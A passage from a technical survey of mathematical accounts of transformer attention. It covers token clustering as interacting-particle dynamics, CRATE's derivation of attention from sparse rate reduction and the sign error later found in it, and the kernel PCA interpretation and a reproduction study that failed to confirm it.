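Their conclusion assumes that order carries no information. In ordinary text, order usually does carry information, and a Bayesian reasoner who suspected that recovery rates were changing over time would also predict different chances for the next patient and the 100th. The drift is strong evidence that these models did not treat the data as interchangeable, which fits the sensitivity to example order that Shen and colleagues measured in LLaMA-7B. The models could still be doing Bayesian inference with a prior that allows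 for order, but nobody has specified such a prior for a language model, and without one the claim yields few testable predictions.

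## Attention as the motion of interacting particles

In the denoising algorithm of the Bayesian account, every layer moves every token, which changes the averages computed for the other tokens in the next layer. The particle account describes this feedback in general. It treats depth as time and tokens as points on a sphere that attention pulls toward one another. Much of the theory concerns where the tokens end up, especially whether they all reach the same point, which would be the extreme case of oversmoothing.

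### From a layer to an equation

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, start from an attention layer with a residual connection. Let m_i be the attention output for token i. The layer adds a small multiple h of this output to the token, and normalization then rescales the result to length 1:

x_i → (x_i + h m_i)/‖x_i + h m_i‖

When h is small, the denominator is about 1 + h(x_i·m_i), so the step is approximately

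x_i → x_i + h(m_i − (x_i·m_i)x_i)

The expression in parentheses is the part of m_i at right angles to x_i. The rest of m_i would only change the token's length, and normalization cancels it. Treating h as a short interval of time and letting it shrink to zero gives the particle equation:

dx_i/dt = m_i − (x_i·m_i)x_i, where m_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j and a_ij is proportional to exp(β x_i·x_j)

As before, a larger β concentrates the attention weights. The equation leaves out or fixes much of a transformer:

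| Part of a transformer | In the particle equation |
|---|---|
| Separate layers | Continuous time |
| Different weights in each layer | The same weights throughout |
| Query and key matrices | W_QᵀW_K/√d is β times the identity |
| Value and output matrices | Their product is the identity |
| Several heads | One head |
| Causal mask | None, so every token attends to all tokens |
| Feed-forward layers | None |

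The choice of value matrix matters most. With minus the identity in its place, the tokens would repel one another.

Two tokens at right angles show how the attraction builds up. In this example β = 1, and each layer adds the full attention output (h = 1) before normalizing:

| Layers completed | Angle between the tokens | Weight each gives the other in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0° | 0.269 |
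| 1 | 72.3° | 0.333 |
| 2 | 52.0° | 0.405 |
| 3 | 32.4° | 0.461 |
| 4 | 17.8° | 0.488 |
| 5 | 9.2° | 0.497 |

As the tokens turn toward each other, their dot product rises, which increases the attention weight each has in the other's update. From then on, the angle between them roughly halves with every layer.

### Why the tokens meet

The central theorem is that in three or more dimensions, for any number of tokens and any β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point. The exceptions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, occupy zero volume in the space of all arrangements. The theorem grew out of research on synchronization. Rigollet (2026) reports in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* that mathematicians have since proved the two-dimensional case too.

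The proof uses an energy for the whole set of tokens:

E = (1/2β) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i·x_j)

This energy is highest when all tokens coincide, and the tokens always move so as to increase it. The softmax denominator changes each token's speed but not its direction. Every path must settle at an arrangement where the energy's gradient is zero. All such arrangements except the single cluster are saddles, where moving in some direction would still increase the energy, and the set of starting arrangements that lead to saddles has zero volume.

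The uphill argument also works for other weights if W_QᵀW_K is symmetric and equal to the value matrix, which is close to the condition Ren and colleagues needed for their energy. Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that tokens converge exponentially fast for any query and key matrices, if the value matrix is the identity and all tokens start in the same half of the sphere. In this proof, the token farthest from the middle of that half can only move inward. Random tokens start in a common half whenever their vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens.

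Normalization affects where tokens end up and how fast they get there. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) studies a model without normalization, in which tokens cluster toward the corners of a polytope (a many-dimensional polygon) when the value matrix is the identity. Rigollet compares two places to normalize, assuming that all pairs of tokens start at the same angle. If normalization comes after attention's output is added to the token, as in the original transformer, the gap between the tokens' cosine similarity and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t). If it comes before attention, as in GPT and LLaMA models, the gap shrinks only like 1/t², because the token vectors keep growing and each new contribution turns them less.

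### Groups that last

Sharper attention can greatly delay convergence. With β = 10, each of the two tokens in the example initially gives the other a weight of only 0.000045. They need about 2,250 layers to halve the angle between them, but only 12 more to reduce it to one degree.

With more tokens, the same effect produces metastability, a long period in which several clusters persist before they merge. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts almost to a point and then stays near its place for a time that grows exponentially with β. The bound on this time contains the factor e^(β(1 − α)), where α is roughly the largest dot product between tokens in different groups. In one of the paper's simulations, five tokens were placed at random on a circle with β = 4, and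 two clusters had formed by time 9 and lasted until at least time 356.

The energy then stays almost constant while the clusters persist and jumps up when two of them merge. Rigollet describes a theorem for the limit of very large β, in which the closest pair of clusters merges while all the others stay still.

He also points out that the particle equation matches blurring mean-shift, a known clustering algorithm. The algorithm estimates the density of the points, moves every point toward denser regions, and repeats the estimate with the moved points. For token vectors of length 1 and a Gaussian kernel, its continuous version is exactly the particle equation. The comparison suggests that the number of early clusters depends on how many peaks the density has, and a sharper kernel reveals more peaks.

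For very large numbers of tokens, even the final state depends on whether the number of tokens, N, or time goes to infinity first. In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) study a model where the vectors lengthen as N grows and tokens do not attend to themselves. If N goes to infinity first, arrangements with many clusters are stable. If N is finite, the clusters can eventually merge, but their lifetime grows exponentially with β√N. Simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens followed this scaling. When the tokens started at random positions, low β led to near-total collapse and high β led to many small clusters.

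A real model has a fixed number of layers, so it may stop at any of these stages. One cluster, several or hundreds could all fit the theory, so predicting the number requires knowing β, the tokens' starting positions and how far each layer moves them.

### Measurements in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model based on BERT. They gave it one paragraph from a randomly chosen Wikipedia entry and plotted histograms of the dot products between all pairs of token vectors at different layers. A dot product of 1 means two normalized vectors coincide. More and more of the dot products came close to 1 up to the 24th layer, the model's last, and the clustering grew stronger when they extended the model to 48 layers.

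ALBERT is a favorable case because, unlike most transformers, it uses the same weights at every layer, as the particle equation assumes. It can therefore also be run past its normal depth, though it wasn't trained for that. Rigollet's survey shows the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, and the last two are from beyond the model's final layer.

The histograms measure a trained model, but they cannot show that attention caused the clustering, because ALBERT also has several heads, feed-forward layers and learned matrices in place of the identity. They also cover only one text, with no untrained model for comparison. The dispute over oversmoothing showed that not all models behave this way.

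Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tested a version of the theory without normalization, in which tokens can also change length. They proved that all tokens shrink to zero under certain conditions on the matrices, roughly when tokens attend to others like themselves and the value matrix reverses what they average. In simulations with other weights, tokens usually grew without limit, in a few groups that each moved in a common direction.

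The researchers then trained a 24-layer language model on Wikipedia text, constraining its matrices to meet the theory's conditions. When they removed normalization and feed-forward layers, the token vectors shrank or grew as predicted. The vectors in GPT-2, which they had not constrained, grew after the same removals. Groups of vectors with similar directions also appeared in the later layers of the complete 24-layer model. These experiments support the equation as a description of stripped-down networks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers built the theory's conditions into the 24-layer model and removed much of what shapes GPT-2's vectors.

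### Random value matrices

Before training, a real transformer's value matrices are random and differ from layer to layer, so the identity matrix describes them poorly. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case in a model with normalization but no feed-forward layers, keeping the query and key matrices fixed. As the number of layers grows, the tokens' motion approaches a random process in which the same noise drives every token.

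For two tokens, with the query–key product equal to the identity, they proved that the tokens end either together or at opposite points. Ending together always has a positive probability. Ending at opposite points has a positive probability only if

d − 2 < cosh(2β)

where d is the length of the token vectors and cosh(2β) is the average of e^(2β) and e^(−2β). The threshold is β ≈ 0.66 for vectors of length 4 and β ≈ 3.46 for vectors of length 512. Below it, the two tokens still collapse to one point.

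Two tokens at opposite points can stay opposite because their attention averages are also opposite. Any value matrix turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs, so a layer moves the tokens in opposite directions. This prevents them from collapsing to a single point, but they still lie on one line and differ only in sign.

Fedorov and colleagues also studied a simplified mixture of a fixed identity matrix and random noise, as a first step toward trained networks. For two tokens and attention without the softmax denominator, the tokens always ended up at the same point when the noise was weak and at opposite points when it was strong.

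For three or more tokens, the evidence comes from simulations. In four dimensions, some runs ended with at least one opposite pair. In a separate experiment, image classifiers with 128 attention layers and no feed-forward layers were more accurate when their value matrices were initialized randomly than when they started as the identity. The experiment did not test whether opposite pairs caused the improvement.

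### Causal attention

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. If the value matrix is the identity, its attention output is its own vector, so it never moves. The second token is drawn toward the first, and later tokens follow. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that in this case all tokens converge to one cluster, whatever the query and key matrices, even though the motion no longer follows the kind of energy used in the earlier proof.

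With another value matrix, the first token moves as well. Suppose the matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A token at (0.6, 0.8) then receives the update (1.2, 0.8), and adding this to the token and normalizing the sum gives about (0.75, 0.66). Repeated layers turn the token toward (1, 0), while a token that starts at (−0.6, 0.8) turns toward (−1, 0). Both endpoints lie along the matrix's top eigenvector, the direction it stretches most.

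Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that later tokens also end at one of these two opposite points. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, proved part of this conjecture and extended it to weights that change with depth. They showed that once all earlier tokens have settled at the two points, the next token keeps returning arbitrarily close to one of them, except along a single path. The result requires the largest eigenvalue to be positive, and they give a two-token example where it fails when that eigenvalue is negative.

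The proof also requires the value matrix to be symmetric, with the same eigenvectors at every layer, and the query–key product to have a special block structure. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in pretrained models. Tokens did form two opposite clusters in their simulations, one of which used 64 tokens in two dimensions, random weights and 5,000 repeated blocks, more than any deployed model has.

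They also cite earlier fine-tuning results for GPT-3 as evidence that the value matrix is especially important. On a task of writing database queries, adapting only the value matrices gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for the query matrices and 70.0% for the key matrices. But on a language-inference task, all three scored about 91%, and adapting queries and keys together did as well as adapting queries and values. Even a clear advantage for the value matrices would not favor the particle account over others, since the value matrices determine what every head passes on.

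### Escape after training

All these theorems take the weights as given, but training adjusts them to reduce a loss. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) kept attention fixed and trained only the feed-forward layers, with a penalty on large weights. Their model uses the same symmetric attention matrix in every layer and adds a little independent noise to each token.

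In this account, attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster, where they stay through most of the network's depth. Near the end, the feed-forward layers can push them away from the cluster to reduce the loss. The push comes late because attention would undo most of an earlier one before the output, so a push in the last layers reduces the loss more for the same penalty.

After one step of gradient descent from zero feed-forward weights, with tokens that start in the clustered state, Isobe and colleagues derived a lower bound on how far the tokens move from that state near the last layers. For fully optimized weights, they proved that the tokens stay exponentially close in energy to a clustered state except near the first and last layers. This result allows the tokens to leave the clustered state near the last layers but does not guarantee that they do. It also assumes that the tokens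 start with some bias toward a cluster and that the possible improvement in loss is small relative to the penalty.

Simulations showed the intermediate stages. With 64 tokens on a circle, the clustered period was longer in deeper networks, while the final period, in which tokens escaped, stayed the same length. The training target affected how strongly and how late they escaped, and strong noise weakened the clustering.

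Isobe and colleagues state that these are not measurements of pretrained transformers. They point to similar patterns in real models, where other researchers have removed large blocks of middle layers with little loss of performance and found that token vectors change sharply near the final layer. They do not claim that their model explains either finding.

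## Attention as compression of the tokens

In the particle account, attention draws tokens together and may merge them into a single point. The compression account treats a milder version of this movement as the purpose of a layer. Tokens should gather near a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat sets through the origin such as lines and planes, while the tokens as a whole stay spread out. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, turned this goal into an objective, derived a layer much like attention from it, and built a working model called CRATE. Researchers can check whether CRATE carries out the procedure it was designed to follow, whereas other accounts start from existing transformers and look for a matching procedure.

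### Measuring the space that tokens fill

The coding rate estimates how much information it takes to store a set of vectors up to a fixed error. It treats the vectors as draws from a Gaussian distribution centered at zero. If the N tokens are the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + cZᵀZ)

The constant c equals d/(Nε²), where d is the length of a token vector and ε is the allowed error. ZᵀZ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens. The determinant, det, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues and measures volume, so the coding rate grows with the space that the tokens fill. For two tokens of length 1, with c = 1:

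| Angle between the tokens | Determinant | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 0.693 |
| 45° | 3.5 | 0.626 |
| 0° | 3 | 0.549 |

Length matters even more than angle in this example. Halving both tokens while keeping them at right angles lowers the coding rate to 0.223.

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximize

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − μ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto each of K subspaces. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and μ sets its weight. A high R(Z) keeps the tokens diverse as a whole, which works against the collapse in the particle account, while a low Rᶜ makes them compact within each subspace.

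Rotating all the tokens and subspaces together leaves both coding rates unchanged, just as rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's behavior unchanged. The penalty on nonzero entries, however, favors particular axes, so a single coordinate can acquire a meaning that it lacks in an ordinary transformer.

### From the objective to a layer

In each CRATE layer, an attention-like step is meant to lower Rᶜ, and a second step, which replaces the feed-forward layer, is meant to handle the rest of the objective.

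Let the columns of U_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace k, and let Y_k = U_kᵀZ be the tokens' coordinates in it. The gradient of Rᶜ is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σ_k U_k Y_k (I + γY_kᵀY_k)⁻¹

where γ plays the role of c within a subspace. For each token, this gradient is what remains after a regularized regression has predicted the token from the others in the same subspace. The inverse is expensive to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace it with I − γY_kᵀY_k, the start of a series that is accurate when γY_kᵀY_k is small.

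They then replace Y_kᵀY_k with its softmax. Their reason is that tokens should be compressed only with others from the same subspace, and softmax turns the dot products into a soft measure of membership. This is a modeling choice and does not follow from the gradient. If the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and the tokens lie close to them, Σ_k U_k Y_k is roughly Z, and a gradient step of size κ becomes

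Z → (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σ_k U_k Y_k softmax(Y_kᵀY_k)

The sum has the form of multi-head attention, with one head per subspace. The same matrix U_kᵀ produces the queries, keys and values, and its transpose U_k is the output matrix. An ordinary head uses four separate matrices for the queries, keys, values and output.

The second step tries to write each token as a combination of a few columns of a learned matrix D, called a dictionary. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem gives

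Z → max(0, Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ημ)

where η is a step size. This resembles a feed-forward layer, although it uses one square matrix instead of two larger ones. Yu and colleagues do not compute R(Z) in this step. They assume that D is close to a rotation, which would leave R(Z) unchanged.

They also arrive at attention through denoising. Suppose a single noisy token comes from one of several subspaces. The best guess at the original is approximately a weighted average of the token's projections onto the subspaces, with softmax weights that favor the longest projections. For example, if the subspaces are the two axes of a plane and there is little noise, the token (0.9, 0.1) moves to about (0.9, 0).

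This softmax assigns weights across subspaces, which correspond to heads, while the softmax in attention assigns them across tokens. With only one token, every attention weight is 1, so the heads' projections add up to (0.9, 0.1) again and remove no noise. Attention therefore lacks the selection among subspaces that makes the denoiser work, although Yu and colleagues call the difference minor.

### What the working model keeps

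The model that Yu and colleagues trained differs from the derivation in two ways. It adds the attention result to Z instead of to (1 − κγ)Z, and it replaces the output matrices U_k with a freely learned matrix.

Replacing the derived output matrix with a learned one raised a mid-sized CRATE's ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 70.8%. But it also breaks the link to the objective, because a learned matrix can send a head's result in any direction, including the opposite of the derived one. Training also adjusts all the matrices to classify images, without using the coding rate. Whether the subspaces end up compressing anything therefore has to be measured.

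Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with ViT, the standard transformer for images:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR100 accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | 81.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | 83.2% |

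At about 22 million parameters, CRATE was less than two points behind ViT on ImageNet, which is impressive for a model with so many tied weights. CRATE looks worse when the sizes differ, since the smallest ViT slightly beat a CRATE more than 13 times as large.

In a longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also tested CRATE on text. A CRATE model with 60 million parameters had an average prediction loss of 4.61 on four text collections, compared with 4.25 for a GPT-2 model with 64 million (lower is better). On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a CRATE model with 61 million parameters scored 74.4, and a BERT model with 41 million scored 77.5.

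When CRATE was trained only to classify images, its attention maps often traced the outlines of objects, and some hand-picked heads responded to legs or ears across different animals. An automatic method that used the models' vectors to locate objects scored 1.3 out of 100 with CRATE-Base and 0.4 with a ViT that had the same layer configuration. When the models were trained with DINO, which needs no labels, ViT scored 2.5 and CRATE scored 1.6. CRATE's advantage therefore depends on how the models are trained, and its tied weights might produce that advantage whether or not attention compresses.

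### Layer-by-layer measurements

To test whether the layers work as derived, Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through trained CRATE models. At each layer they measured Rᶜ after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries after the sparsifying step. Both fell from layer to layer in most cases, though the share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer. Untrained models did not show the same steady decline, which became clearer as training went on.

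These measurements support the claim that the model as a whole compresses tokens. They are weaker evidence about attention, because they compare the output of one attention step with the output of the next. A sparsifying step and normalization come between the two, and either could cause the decrease. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the two values of Rᶜ are computed with different subspaces. Isolating the effect of attention requires measuring Rᶜ just before and just after the attention step, with the same subspaces.

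### The sign problem

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) made that comparison in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that the derived attention step raises Rᶜ.

The error comes from the approximation. Rᶜ is the sum of ½ log λ over the eigenvalues λ of the matrices I + γY_kᵀY_k, all of which are at least 1. Near λ = 1,

½ log λ ≈ (λ − 1)/2 − (λ − 1)²/4

The first-order term, (λ − 1)/2, produces the part of the gradient step that shrinks Z by the factor 1 − κγ. CRATE leaves out this shrinking and keeps only the part that comes from −(λ − 1)²/4. That term gets lower as λ grows, so descending on it pushes λ up. Starting from λ = 2, where ½ log λ is 0.347, one descent step of size 1 on λ gives:

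| Function to descend on | Slope at λ = 2 | New λ | New value of ½ log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ log λ | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.280 |
| Both terms of the approximation | 0 | 2 | 0.347 |
| −(λ − 1)²/4 alone | −1/2 | 2.5 | 0.458 |

The middle row shows that restoring the missing term would not always be enough. The two terms cancel at λ = 2, and for larger eigenvalues the two-term approximation points in the wrong direction.

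Hu and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy experiment. They passed 196 random tokens of length 384 through 12 layers that contained only the derived attention update, with six random subspaces per layer. The update raised Rᶜ in every layer, and Rᶜ generally rose with depth.

Much of the increase in coding rate can come from longer vectors. For two tokens of length 1 at right angles, with one subspace that covers the whole plane and γ = 1, adding the attention averages stretches both tokens to a length of about 1.75 and raises the coding rate from 0.693 to 1.38. Rescaling them to length 1 leaves only the change in angle, from 90° to 72.3° as in the particle example, and brings the coding rate down to 0.681, slightly below its initial value. CRATE normalizes tokens before each attention and sparsifying step, so an update that expands tokens when applied alone could still contribute to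 compression in the full model.

### Four versions of the model

If compression is what makes CRATE work, correcting the sign should help. Hu and colleagues trained four versions on two small image datasets, with and without a penalty that rewards the last layer for meeting the sparse rate reduction objective:

| Version | Attention update | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 with penalty | CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 with penalty |
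|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Added, with the derived output matrix | 76.87% | 77.61% | 43.40% | 44.53% |
| CRATE-N | Subtracted, with the derived output matrix | 81.52% | 81.91% | 55.11% | 55.62% |
| CRATE-T | Added, with the derived output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 85.52% | 60.59% | 60.69% |
| CRATE | Added, with a learned output matrix | 86.67% | 86.79% | 62.40% | 62.52% |

Correcting the sign improved accuracy by almost five points on CIFAR10 and almost 12 on CIFAR100, which supports the theory. But CRATE-T was more accurate still, even though its transposed matrix no longer returns a head's result to that head's own subspace, and the objective doesn't justify the change. Hu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

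Hu and colleagues also tracked the full objective, written as μ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z) so that lower is better. In randomly initialized models, it fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the last three. This happened in all four versions, including those whose attention update has the wrong sign, so a falling objective does not show that attention is compressing tokens. They suspect that the step that sets negative entries to zero also promotes compression.

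Training the models to classify then made the objective worse, raising its value at nearly every layer in all four versions. The only exceptions were in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the models compress too much at initialization and that training recovers information the task needs.

This seems to conflict with the finding that training improved compression and sparsity in CRATE. However, the datasets differed, and Yu and colleagues did not measure R(Z) layer by layer. Rᶜ and the number of nonzero entries can both fall while the full objective gets worse, if R(Z) falls by more.

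The strongest support for the objective comes from comparing models. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR10 to the same training loss, varying the version, width, batch size, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They tested whether models that better met the objective, averaged over layers, also had a smaller gap between validation and training loss. Among models with token vectors of length 384, the rank correlation was 0.445, so the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. This was the highest correlation among the 23 measures they tested, slightly above the 0.415 for a measure of how clearly a model separates the correct class from the others.

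The correlation was 0.714 across the four versions of CRATE but −0.067 across batch sizes. The objective is therefore most informative about differences in design, though only within this family of models.

The penalty in the table is a more direct test because it changes only the objective. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. The gains were largest for CRATE-C, at 0.74 and 1.13 points. The working CRATE gained only 0.12 points on each dataset, which chance differences between training runs could explain.

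### Later models and ordinary transformers

The longer version of the CRATE paper keeps the same attention update and adds a decoder, which reconstructs an image from the encoder's output. The encoder adds the attention result, and the decoder subtracts it because it is meant to undo the compression. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, the encoder should subtract and the decoder should add. The encoder and decoder could still fill in images with 75% of their patches hidden. Their validation error was 0.303, against 0.267 for a standard model with more than three times as many parameters. Both halves have learned output matrices that can reverse the sign, as the learned value matrices did in the experiment that reversed the learning step of test-time training layers.

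Yu and colleagues also cite a 2024 follow-up by Yang and colleagues, which used a light training recipe to greatly improve CRATE-like models on vision tasks. The models closed much of the gap to conventional transformers on some of these tasks, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains.

The account explains much less about transformers that were not designed to compress. Yu and colleagues applied their layer-by-layer measurements to pretrained ViT models and found that the models do not optimize the objective. That result is hard to interpret because computing Rᶜ requires a set of subspaces. In CRATE, a single matrix shared by the queries, keys and values defines them. An ordinary head has a different matrix for each, and Hu and colleagues note that the measure is not properly defined in that case.

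Yu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that large models such as GPT-4 probably do nothing beyond mechanical compression and interpolation, and write that "compression is all there is". Their experiments do not support this if compression means sparse rate reduction, because the ordinary transformers they tested did not optimize it. In a broader sense of compression, any model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, since predictable text needs fewer bits to store. But this is also true of a recurrent network without attention, so it is no reason to interpret an attention head as a compression step.

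## Attention as kernel principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most. In a table of people's heights and weights, for example, the first principal component runs roughly from short, light people to tall, heavy ones. A person's position along that line captures much of the information in both measurements. In the PCA account of attention, a head projects queries onto directions determined by the keys in the current context, whereas CRATE projects tokens onto subspaces learned during training.

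PCA subtracts the mean from every data point and computes the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A point's projection onto a component is its dot product with a vector of length 1 in that direction.

Kernel PCA maps each point x to a feature vector, φ(x), so that components can follow curved patterns in the original data. The feature vector may have infinitely many entries, but the method never has to compute them. Each component is a weighted sum of the data points' feature vectors, so the method needs only the dot products between those vectors, which the kernel supplies.

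### From a projection to the attention formula

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, treat a head's keys as the data and a query as a new point. They start from features ψ whose dot products equal the attention kernel, exp(x·y/√d), and rescale them:

φ(x) = ψ(x)/g(x), where g(x) = Σ_j exp(x·k_j/√d)

For a query, g(q) is the softmax denominator. For a key, g(k) is the sum of its kernel scores with all the keys, including itself.

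A principal component of the keys' features has the form

u = Σ_j a_j (φ(k_j) − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the mean of the keys' features. The coefficients a_j form an eigenvector of the centered Gram matrix K̃, which holds the dot products between all pairs of centered key features. Projecting the query onto u and collecting terms gives

φ(q)·u = Σ_j [exp(q·k_j/√d)/g(q)] × (a_j − ā)/g(k_j)

where ā is the mean of the coefficients. The part in square brackets is the attention weight. The projection therefore equals one coordinate of a head's output, provided that the matching coordinate of each value is

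v_j = (a_j − ā)/g(k_j)

Each value coordinate corresponds to one component, so a head with 64 value coordinates projects onto 64 components.

One objection to the kernel account, that scores between tokens need not be symmetric, does not apply to this derivation. The kernel compares vectors in a single space containing both queries and keys, and it is symmetric in those vectors even if W_Q and W_K differ. The derivation omits the usual subtraction of φ̄ from the query's features, but this only shifts every query's output by the same amount.

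### What the values would have to be

The formula for the values is a real restriction. Multiplying each v_j by g(k_j) and adding over the tokens gives the sum of a_j − ā, which is always zero:

Σ_j g(k_j) v_j = 0

Every g(k_j) is positive, so each value coordinate must be positive for some tokens and negative for others, unless it is zero for all of them. The three-token example has no negative values and cannot qualify:

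| Token | Key | g(k) | Value in the example | Value for kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 4 | 10.45 | (7, 0) | (0.27, 0.70) |
| 2 | ln 2 | 5.23 | (0, 7) | (0.06, −2.41) |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | (7, 7) | (−1.05, 1.76) |

The example's values, weighted by g(k), add up to about (94, 58) instead of (0, 0). The last column does satisfy the condition, and would still do so if all the signs in either of its coordinates were reversed.

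The output is also too long to be a projection of φ(q), since a projection cannot be longer than the original vector. For the query of 1, φ(q) has a squared length of e/49, or about 0.055, while the head's output of (5, 3) has a squared length of 34. With the values in the last column, the output would be about (0.02, −0.04).

The required values also depend on the whole context, because every key affects g and the eigenvectors. Removing the third token leaves only one component, and the first two tokens then need values of 0.56 and −1.24. In a real head, W_V computes each value from that token's vector alone, so in the first layer a token's value cannot depend on the other tokens. Later layers are less constrained, because their token vectors already contain information from the context. A causal mask adds another difficulty, because different queries then attend to different sets of keys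 but share the same values.

Teo and Nguyen's theorem gives exact formulas for the values, but its last sentence lets the model learn them as W_V x_j instead. The result then covers every softmax head, including heads whose values are far from those of kernel PCA, so the algebra no longer shows that a head projects anything onto principal components. Whether it does depends on the learned values. Teo and Nguyen claim that these converge to the exact values in the theorem, but they support this with experiments and leave a proof to future work.

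### The original evidence

Teo and Nguyen trained ViT-tiny, a 12-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. They first tracked the projection error, which measures how much of the queries' features the components fail to capture. They computed it as the average of

‖φ(q_i)‖² − ‖h_i‖²

where h_i is the head's output for query i. The error fell during training, and they concluded that the model was learning to perform PCA.

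This formula measures the error only if the outputs are projections onto perpendicular components of length 1, which the experiment was supposed to establish. For the query in the example, it gives 0.055 − 34, or about −33.9, but a squared distance cannot be negative.

In their second experiment, Teo and Nguyen calculated the coefficients that the trained values would imply. If these coefficients form an eigenvector, multiplying them by K̃ scales them all by the same factor. Teo and Nguyen divided each entry of the product by N times the original coefficient, where N is the number of tokens, and found that the ratios within each vector differed very little. For comparison, the eigenvalues they reported had an average size of 40.07 and a maximum of 648.46.

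Recovering the coefficients requires undoing the subtraction of their mean, which is impossible because different lists can give the same result. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become (−1, 0, 1). The matrix that subtracts the mean therefore has no inverse, but the calculation uses one.

Teo and Nguyen also built the predicted structure into attention by subtracting a weighted average of the values from each value. The better of two versions raised ViT-tiny's accuracy from 72.18% to 73.02%. They took this gain as further evidence that ordinary attention approximates kernel PCA, but it is at least as easy to explain if ordinary attention lacks the added structure.

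### The failed reproduction

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, directly compared trained values with those kernel PCA predicts. For each head in ten vision transformers trained on ImageNet, they computed K̃ from the keys and used its top eigenvectors to construct the predicted values, which avoids the impossible inversion. They tested all 1,140 heads on 100 images each, and the two sets of values did not agree entry by entry, within a small tolerance, in any of the 114,000 tests.

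That test is stricter than the theory, since an eigenvector can have either sign and nothing fixes which component goes with which value coordinate. Sarıtaş and Yıldız therefore also compared directions, first in the given order and then with the pairing of coordinates that gave the best match. They added two versions of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens. All these measures equal 1 for a perfect match. The same tests on BERT and eight related language models gave similar results:

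| Measure | Ten vision models | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, given order | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity, best pairing | 0.29 to 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.45 |

Choosing the best pairing raises the similarity even between unrelated vectors, and there is no untrained model for comparison, so it is unclear whether training contributed anything to these scores.

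Linear CKA is the most informative measure here because rotating the value coordinates leaves it unchanged. Only the product of W_V and W_O matters, so W_O could undo a rotation in W_V, but that rotation could still make the cosine measures miss a match. Linear CKA could also miss a match if W_V stretched some coordinates and W_O shrank them again. Neither rotating nor stretching the coordinates would affect whether the zero-sum condition holds, so checking that condition directly would be a useful further test.

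Sarıtaş and Yıldız next examined the falling projection error. The original plot showed the error's logarithm without saying so, and the code left out a scaling factor, which inflated the squared length of φ(q) to as much as e³⁵. After correcting the code and retraining two small models, they found that the squared length of φ(q) stayed around 0.001, while the outputs' squared length was orders of magnitude larger. The error fell mainly because the outputs shrank. Outputs this long cannot be projections of φ(q), but they could be projections multiplied by a large constant, which W_O could cancel. The low CKA scores are evidence against that possibility too.

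The eigenvalues did not match either. In the ten vision models, their averages ranged from 0.000033 to 0.000067, roughly a millionth of the reported 40.07. The largest eigenvalue was about 0.0003.

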